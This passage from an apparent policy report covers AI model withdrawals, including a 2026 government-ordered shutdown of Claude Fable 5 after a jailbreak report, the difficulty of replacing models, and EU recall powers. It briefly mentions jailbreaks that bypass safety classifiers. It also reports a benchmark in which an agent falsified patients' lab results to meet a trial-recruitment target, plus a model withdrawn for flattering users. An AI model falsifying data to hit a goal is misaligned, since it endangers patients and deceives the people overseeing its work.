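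A duty to stop using a withdrawn model might still be worth writing into an AI licence. Large banks and hospital groups, the deployers that the most people depend on, have lawyers who would take it seriously even if the provider could not check compliance. The drawback is that companies dislike building on something a supplier can take away. If Meta reserved the right to withdraw its models and Alibaba did not, some deployers would choose Alibaba's Qwen.

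### A customer that wants no off switch

The US government wants the opposite kind of clause for its armed forces. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It orders the defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

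This wording bars a supplier from having an off switch at all, so a promise never to use one would not satisfy it. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is milder. It describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval", which suggests that a provider could still withdraw a model if the government agreed.

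The memorandum binds agencies, so it reaches companies only through their contracts. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A firm that sells the military a product built on a hosted model would therefore have trouble if the model's provider kept its standard right to suspend service. The military's terms would pass through the firm to the provider, but a safety withdrawal needs the provider's terms to bind the firm and the military.

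The government has a reasonable case. A unit that loses a system during an operation may lose lives, and replacing a model can take months. A supplier with an off switch could also use it as leverage in a policy dispute, or an enemy might find a way to trigger it. The White House also complains that earlier policy left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Hospitals and emergency services could make a similar argument about continuity.

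Exempting the military from a provider's off switch could leave the worst risk in place. An unreliable model is no safer in military use, and a fault might do more damage there than for any other customer. The provider may also be the first to know that a model is unsafe, and it may be unable to publish the evidence without teaching people how to exploit the fault. Without an off switch, it would have to persuade officials to stop using the model, and they may have strong reasons to keep it running.

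The two demands can partly be reconciled. A contract could require the provider to report a serious fault to the military at once and supply a replacement, but let the government decide when to stop using the model. That seems defensible for an agency with its own experts and a tested backup. It would work poorly for most companies, which have neither, and it would fail even for the military if nobody there had the authority to decide quickly.

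Others have found the policy inconsistent. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls the memorandum a "study in conflicting impulses" because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the limits that suppliers build into it. In *Harden It or Ship It?*, the law firm Ward & Berry finds that the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from three days earlier give companies "competing" instructions.

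A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of two of its models. Just Security pointed out that the government was making a supplier cut off allied governments, even though the memorandum says no supplier should be able to cut off the United States.

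## What happened when a model was withdrawn from every customer in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by about 10 pm on Friday it had cut off every customer from both. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline. Several companies that resold the models or built on them posted notices that night and the next day, so the withdrawal can be traced from Anthropic to these companies and then to their customers.

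Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was the version for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking.

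### From Amazon's report to the government's letter

On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models through Bedrock, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that officials had not objected.

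Officials first spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

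The letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the country. An account may also belong to a company that has staff from a dozen countries and sells a product to people whose nationality it has never asked about. The order therefore had the same practical effect as the telephone demand that Anthropic had resisted a few hours earlier. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed nationality checks.

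### How the shutdown reached other companies

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice on a website that collects status pages. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, still had access at 9:01 pm and ran a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a greeting just before 9:58 pm. The 37th, a minute later, got a "not found" error with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. It is unclear why the shutdown took about an hour after the announcement, but Anthropic may have cut customers off in stages.

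The withdrawal was less disruptive for people who used Fable in Claude's own apps than for developers who called it from a program. App users' open sessions ended and Anthropic sent their new questions to older models, according to TheNote's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, which summarises a VentureBeat article. Claude Marketplaces, a small website that covers Claude products, likewise reported that new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable by name got errors.

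Amazon also had to act, because it runs Bedrock's copies of Claude. Its notice went up at 9:26 pm, 36 minutes after Anthropic's, and is preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" and that customers could keep using the others "in full confidence". Amazon normally promises Bedrock's customers six months' notice before it retires most models, but its customer agreement makes an exception for legal requirements, so it probably didn't have to wait. It also had no reason to resist, because it had itself told the government about the jailbreak.

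The timing at Google and Microsoft is harder to establish. Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable Fable on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so both had stopped offering it, but Anthropic did not say when. Microsoft had offered Fable on Foundry since the model's launch day. In a July update, Microsoft (2026) said that Anthropic operates the Claude models on Foundry, which suggests that Anthropic could have stopped Fable there without waiting for Microsoft.

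GitHub added Fable to its programming assistant, Copilot, on 9 June. Three days later, GitHub (2026) put a note at the top of its launch announcement saying that it had suspended Fable everywhere in Copilot, effective that day, and that all other Claude models still worked.

Other companies reacted only after requests for the model had begun to fail, and may have learned of the withdrawal from their own error messages. GitLab, which runs a rival service for programmers, offered Fable in the menu of its AI chat. When Anthropic cut off the model, every request for it failed, and the chat service's error rates stayed high until GitLab removed Fable from the menu. In its incident record, *Duo* (2026), GitLab told users to select another model by hand. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes requests on to AI models, reported failed Fable requests at 4:25 am on Saturday, more than six hours after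 Willison lost access. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) dates the end of that incident to 15 June, but Fable was still unavailable then, so Netlify presumably closed the record because it could do nothing more.

Users of the code editor Cursor saw a message about "trouble finding the resource you requested", which didn't state the cause. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member then explained that Fable was unavailable "as per US government citation". One customer had just upgraded to a more expensive plan to use Fable and wanted a refund. The thread began as a report of an unrelated fault, so some of its complaints are not about the shutdown.

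Routing services were a possible weak point. LLM Gateway, for example, could reach Fable through both Anthropic and Bedrock. According to its *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, it closed both routes and set its software to skip the model automatically. Customers who asked for Fable by name got error 410, the web's standard code for something permanently gone, although the company described the suspension as temporary. It attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter with Anthropic" and did not mention the government. Vercel, another routing service, did cite the directive in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, and said it did not know if or when the model would return.

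Anthropic had never published the weights of Claude Fable 5, so every copy that customers could reach was on servers run by Anthropic or one of a few cloud companies. A router such as OpenRouter therefore could not have found another supplier for long. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a monitoring page that tested the model every five minutes, still showed it offline at both Anthropic and OpenRouter on 20 June.

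| Eastern time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak | Axios |
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | IsDown |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon announces the suspension on Bedrock | IsDown |
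| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's requests to Anthropic begin to fail | Willison |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests for Fable are failing | Pingoru |

Anthropic could withdraw Fable quickly because it and a few cloud companies controlled the servers. The shutdown needed one decision by Anthropic, under orders, and the cooperation of those companies, whereas refusing MD2 had taken separate decisions by three library projects and then by the distributors. GitHub, GitLab and Vercel did not have to agree that Fable was dangerous, and they gave no opinion on it in their notices. They cited the directive or Anthropic's statement and told users which models still worked. If GitLab had disagreed with the decision, it could only have chosen whether to keep listing a model that no longer worked.

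Officials first tried persuasion, the only method available in 2009. They spent most of Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it did so only when the law required it.

### How much the shutdown disrupted

The companies' notices give no counts of failed requests or affected customers, so the evidence of disruption is mostly anecdotal. GitLab classed its incident as severity 3. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work than Fable had been.

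The withdrawal may also have disrupted Opus 4.8, the suggested substitute. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on that model from 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable and was advised to use Opus 4.8 instead. A rush of redirected customers could have caused the errors, but Anthropic had reported similar ones on its Opus models several times that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

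The damage was limited because Fable was withdrawn three days after its release. Companies had had little time to build anything that depended on it, and many had never turned it on. GitHub had left it off by default for business customers, partly because Anthropic insisted on keeping Fable users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Microsoft had also left it off by default in its office software. itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, describes Fable as a preview "for evaluation and experimentation, not production use". Most customers could return to the model they had used before Fable.

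Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is probably the number who could have used Fable. Far fewer can have relied on it by Friday. If the government had ordered the removal of a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, Anthropic could have stopped it just as quickly, but the consequences would have been much worse.

### Was the shutdown justified?

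Anthropic judged the danger by what the jailbreak had produced. The government seems to have judged it by what Fable's safeguards were holding back.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so it could make sure the government's own defences were ready. On this view, even a small hole in the safeguards is alarming because they restrict the most capable hacking model in the world, and somebody may find a larger hole next. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and argued that the government would not have issued the order if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem when officials raised it.

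Anthropic had helped to make this case by arguing, when it first presented Mythos, that the model was too dangerous for a broad release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that described its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Anthropic, outside firms and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, without anyone finding one. The method in Amazon's report had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that if one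 narrow finding were enough for a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

This first account did not mention that, in one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. It had since given the same problem to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

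If those tests are right, an attacker who wanted this particular help lost very little when Fable was removed. Moonshot generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so the attacker could have got the same help from a copy that no letter to a provider would have switched off. But the comparison does not fully answer the government's worry about abilities that the jailbreak had not yet reached.

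Two outside judgements support Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She considered the model's behaviour in the report the kind of help defenders need from AI. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, which makes her less independent. The other judgement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. The department had acted because Fable's safeguards failed, and the center examined those safeguards as they were before and after the shutdown. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

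On the public evidence, cutting off every customer looks disproportionate, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and Amazon told Axios that it does not share details of its discussions with governments. The evidence against MD2 had been public, whereas a deployer in June 2026 had to choose whom to believe. That choice did not affect whether Fable worked. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since Amazon could not responsibly publish a working jailbreak.

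Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. The government had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since February, and Kahn reports that some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the same administration, could not tell whether officials meant to hurt Anthropic or had taken national security to an extreme. He also found it absurd to keep American models from Britain while favouring the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

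### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone. This order makes some sense because the government could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on its own services on 1 July. GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot the same day, as a post copied by traeai shows. For Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic promised only to bring it back "as quickly as possible".

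The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) still described both models as suspended on 23 June, and Anthropic's *Release notes* list no return before 1 July. Some minor websites wrongly put the return on 18 or 19 June, and some say that users faced identity checks. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 API Is Back* reports that access returned on 19 June after nine days, though only seven had passed since the shutdown. Anthropic did not announce identity checks when Fable came back, and it no longer needed to know who was a foreign national because the government had lifted the restriction.

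Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so Fable became slightly less useful to ordinary developers who had never tried to evade the safeguards.

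Anthropic also limited how much Fable its subscribers could use. Until 7 July, most paid plans let customers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they were to pay for it separately. These limits were due to a shortage of computing capacity, not safety, and Anthropic soon relaxed them. From 20 July, its Max and Team Premium plans included Fable permanently. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

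Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to have its staff help them run tests before release. It also promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers after a request from the government, so the June order may have made other companies more willing to cooperate without being ordered to.

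Neither side had an agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic acknowledged this on 30 June and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
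- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

A scale like this would have helped the two sides describe Amazon's finding in the same terms, but it might not have ended their argument. The scale's first point compares a jailbreak with what weaker models already offer, which is how Anthropic defended Fable in June, and the finding would have scored low on it. An official who cared more about the abilities the safeguards still blocked could have accepted the score and ordered the shutdown anyway.

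## Can a company replace a withdrawn model as easily as a hash function?

Website owners who gave up MD2 could switch to SHA-1, and their visitors noticed no difference. Language models are less interchangeable. Two models can accept the same request and answer it differently, so a product that a company has adjusted to one model's behavior may fail with another.

Switching models often takes only a few lines of code. The harder part is finding out what the switch has broken.

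### What changes when the model changes

Even upgrading to a newer model from the same provider makes some answers worse. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions about specialist knowledge, hard mathematics and following instructions. Each model answered every question 50 times, because a model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. The paper counts a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

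GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 on the 300 instruction-following questions, but it did reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of them. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might never notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so easier tasks would probably show less change.

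Tursio, a company whose product turns plain questions into database queries, had this kind of trouble. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model, passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k. Tursio first moved to GPT-4.5-preview, where the prompts passed 97.3 per cent of the tests, but OpenAI then retired that model on three months' notice. On GPT-4.1 the prompts passed 98 per cent. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and often left out steps that the prompts had not spelled out, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". It passed every test once the developers had written such rules into the prompts.

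How much performance a company loses by keeping its old prompts depends on which prompts they are compared with. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used software to find the best prompt for each of several models on a set of programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7 per cent of them with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5 per cent with its own. Two other papers compared prompts borrowed from another model with the new model's ordinary starting prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4 per cent. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairs of models and hurt in 16. A borrowed prompt therefore often works tolerably, though a tailored one may do much better. Software can do much of the rewriting. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*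 describes a tool that matched experts' prompts with 97 per cent less manual work, although rules about output format still needed separate attention.

Products that let a model run commands have a further problem, because models tend to use different tools. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared two models in similar software. Claude Opus 4.7 regularly used the built-in editing command, while GPT-5.5 rarely used it and mostly changed files by running short Python scripts. If a company had blocked such scripts as a precaution, GPT-5.5 might not be able to do the job.

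Models also differ in what they refuse to do. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Changing provider may make a bigger difference, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found refusals more stable within a family of models than between families. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), Gemma kept to its rules under pressure 97.1 per cent of the time and GLM 93.8 per cent. The gap is only 3.3 points, but a product moved from Gemma to GLM would break its rules under pressure about twice as often.

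A careful replacement can still leave a company better off. Verint, which sells software to call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) started with eleven models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. They dropped two that could not keep to the product's output format, three that the tests did not show to be more accurate than Haiku, and one that was too slow. Of the remaining five, only Qwen3-32B was available in every region Verint needed. It could not process files, so Verint replaced Haiku with two models, using Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for files and Qwen3-32B for the rest.

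The new arrangement was cheaper and answered more questions correctly in Verint's tests. The old prompt carried over surprisingly well, and Qwen3-32B needed only some added examples of the right format. But Verint still had a working model to compare the candidates with. After an emergency withdrawal, it would have had to choose a replacement with the service already down.

### How long companies take to switch

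Many developers don't replace a model until after it has stopped working, even when they have months of warning. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved open-source projects off retired models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among changes involving models that had shut down by the time of the study, Kim estimates that 82 per cent came after the shutdown date. Popular projects did not switch earlier than obscure ones.

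The figure overstates how careless developers were. Two people read a sample of the late changes and judged that only 40 per cent repaired something broken. Another 45 per cent were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and some of those projects may not have been in active use. Private business code may also follow a different pattern.

| What the provider retired | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
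|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 91% |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim concludes that longer notice helps, but the table only partly supports this. In these examples, six months' notice worked no better than two. The one clear success, the Assistants API, had a year's notice, but it was a way of connecting to OpenAI's models rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead.

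Switching models usually took little work. Products that only send prompts needed a median of six new lines of code, and agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, needed 63. Products built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because developers had to repeat the fine-tuning on a new model. Few developers seem to have checked the results, since only 4.5 per cent of the change descriptions mentioned a set of tests.

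Of the changes made after the shutdown, only 9 per cent came within a week and 55 per cent within three months. Developers who already routed their requests through software that can reach several models had less to change, but did not make the change any earlier. In an emergency withdrawal, the hosted model would stop without notice, and many products would stay broken for weeks.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

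OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default, but many users still wanted the older model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Within days, OpenAI let Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o again (Windows Central, *OpenAI Brings Back GPT-4o for Paid Users*). The following week it restored the model for all paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

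Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. In about 13 per cent, users said they relied on GPT-4o for work, and one creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but can't be used to estimate how many users felt the same.

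The second removal went through. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That gave users 15 days, which is not obviously "plenty of notice". Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. Developers are due to lose it on 14 January 2027, 17 months after the first removal.

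Some people thought GPT-4o was unsafe as well as old. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it in April 2025 because the update made the model too flattering. One critic, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, argued that GPT-4o reinforced users' delusions and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. If so, the people most affected by a fault may resist a withdrawal hardest. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o switched off in August 2025, but it restored the model after customers objected. It might have kept the model off if it had presented the removal as an emergency.

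### When withdrawal does harm

In some products, a faulty model is still better than none. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Its pharmacists miss 30 dangerous prescriptions a year on their own and 10 with the model's help. Researchers then discover a fault that makes the model overlook another five. The hospital would miss 15 with the faulty model, so shutting the model down immediately would double the number of missed prescriptions until a replacement was ready. If the fault instead let an outsider alter prescriptions, the hospital should probably stop using the model at once.

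The June 2026 shutdown also deprived computer security defenders of Claude Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers could keep using other models. In public services the damage might be less visible. If a benefits office lost the model it used for translation, for example, some claimants could miss a deadline because they could not read their letters.

A withdrawal is most dangerous when nobody notices that the model is gone. Kim found that in about 8 per cent of genuine migrations, the product had hidden the error from its users, for example by showing an apology, a blank result or a made-up answer. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the prescription checker failed this way, it might report every prescription as safe.

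A backup model helps if the deployer has tested it on the deployer's own use cases before an emergency. Those tests can go out of date because a provider may change the model behind a name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that it was serving the model described in its safety reports. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A deployer should therefore choose a backup with a fixed version where it can, and repeat the tests regularly.

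A deployer without a good backup can reduce the service. The hospital could send only high-risk prescriptions for a second human check, and accept that this takes longer. It can do this only if it has kept enough staff who know how to work without the model.

A provider can also stage the shutdown by ending low-risk uses first and giving hospitals a few more days. The provider must then know which customers are hospitals, and the fault stays active for longer where mistakes do the most harm. Deployers can introduce the replacement in stages too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends trying an update on a small part of the traffic and returning to the old version if the update performs badly. After a safety withdrawal the old version is no longer available, so the deployer needs a different fallback.

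### Is the substitute safer?

SHA-1 had weaknesses in 2009, but it was not vulnerable to the preimage attack that made MD2 dangerous. It is much harder to know whether a substitute for an AI model has the same fault or a worse one.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models break rules to reach a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model, MiniMax M2.7, changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify.

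Li and colleagues also compared older and newer models in nine product families. The newer model broke the rules more often in four families and less often in five, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The two clear changes were both increases, from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 40.0 per cent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. The scenarios are artificial, so these rates do not estimate how often the models misbehave in real products, but they do show that a deployer cannot assume a newer model is safer.

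Most deployers would also choose a substitute that is fairly likely to share the fault. In Kim's data, about 70 per cent of the developers who named their new model had stayed with the same provider, and only 8 per cent had switched. A provider often reuses training data and methods, so a fault that comes from either could appear in several of its models.

Changing provider may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was substantial, and it was greater among more accurate models, which a deployer would most want as substitutes. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same situation also seems to have led models from different providers to break rules. Across twelve models from many companies, agents broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing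 a journal article, but in only 4.5 per cent when doing a very similar task for a grant application.

Attackers may be able to reuse their methods as well. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes prompts that look like nonsense to people but make a model respond as if to an ordinary request. Software generated 100 of them using Vicuna, an open-weight model. On every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half got the researchers' top score for how well they worked. These prompts were not attacks, and newer models may behave differently. But an attacker who found a jailbreak on an open-weight model could at least try it on the withdrawn model's replacement. Other models could also produce the exploit demonstration in the Fable case.

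A withdrawn model's replacement may have the same fault, and if most deployers choose the same replacement, they will again depend on a single model. Whoever announces a withdrawal should first run the likely substitutes through the test that exposed the fault, and tell deployers which ones passed.

The old model's work can also influence its successor. An agent on a long task often keeps a record of earlier steps, which a new model reads when it takes over. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a small Qwen model scored about 35 points higher when given a larger model's record, and on some tasks its reasoning became more like the larger model's. The experiment did not test whether unsafe habits carry over too. Until someone tests this, a deployer replacing an unsafe model would be wise to check the old records or start without them.

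## Which governments can order a withdrawal, and whom does the order reach?

The European Union has the clearest power to order a withdrawal. Its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, act against foundation models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models". The United States has no equivalent law, so in June 2026 it used export controls to stop Claude Fable 5.

### What the EU can ask a provider to do

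Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may also ask the provider to meet its other legal duties or reduce a serious risk. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

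The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "withdrawal" narrowly under the Act, as keeping a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. "Recall" means getting the product back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If 500 companies used a faulty model, the Commission would probably need a recall to make them all stop.

Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and the Act has no separate definitions for models. This should matter little for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off. It is much less clear what recalling an open-weight model would involve. The definition of a recall covers any measure "aiming to" achieve one, so a provider could argue that it had complied by deleting its files and asking everyone to stop, even if most copies kept running.

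The Commission can have a model tested before it makes a request. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the provider's information is not enough to judge whether it has followed the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a "systemic risk", a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through the products built on them. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending a formal alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers can demand the model's weights and the same access as the provider's employees. They can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record the testers' activity.

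Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk, and the results must raise a "serious and substantiated concern". It sets neither condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the whole article as applying once officials have found a breach or a serious systemic risk. That seems the sensible reading, since otherwise withdrawal or recall, the harshest measure, would have a weaker test than measures to reduce a risk.

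The ordinary process is likely to be slow. The European Commission calls informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers only if those talks are not enough. According to the unofficial copy of the Act at Springlex, providers also have the procedural rights that EU law gives to makers of other products. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 more days for a written reply.

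The July 2026 regulation added a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, for example when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. It needs only a prima facie finding (one based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight) that the provider has broken the law. The rule has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider might challenge it in court, because the AI Act required the Commission to write detailed procedures but did not mention interim bans on models.

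Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so a provider that wanted to keep its model running in the meantime would have to ask the court for a suspension.

### How the EU has used these powers so far

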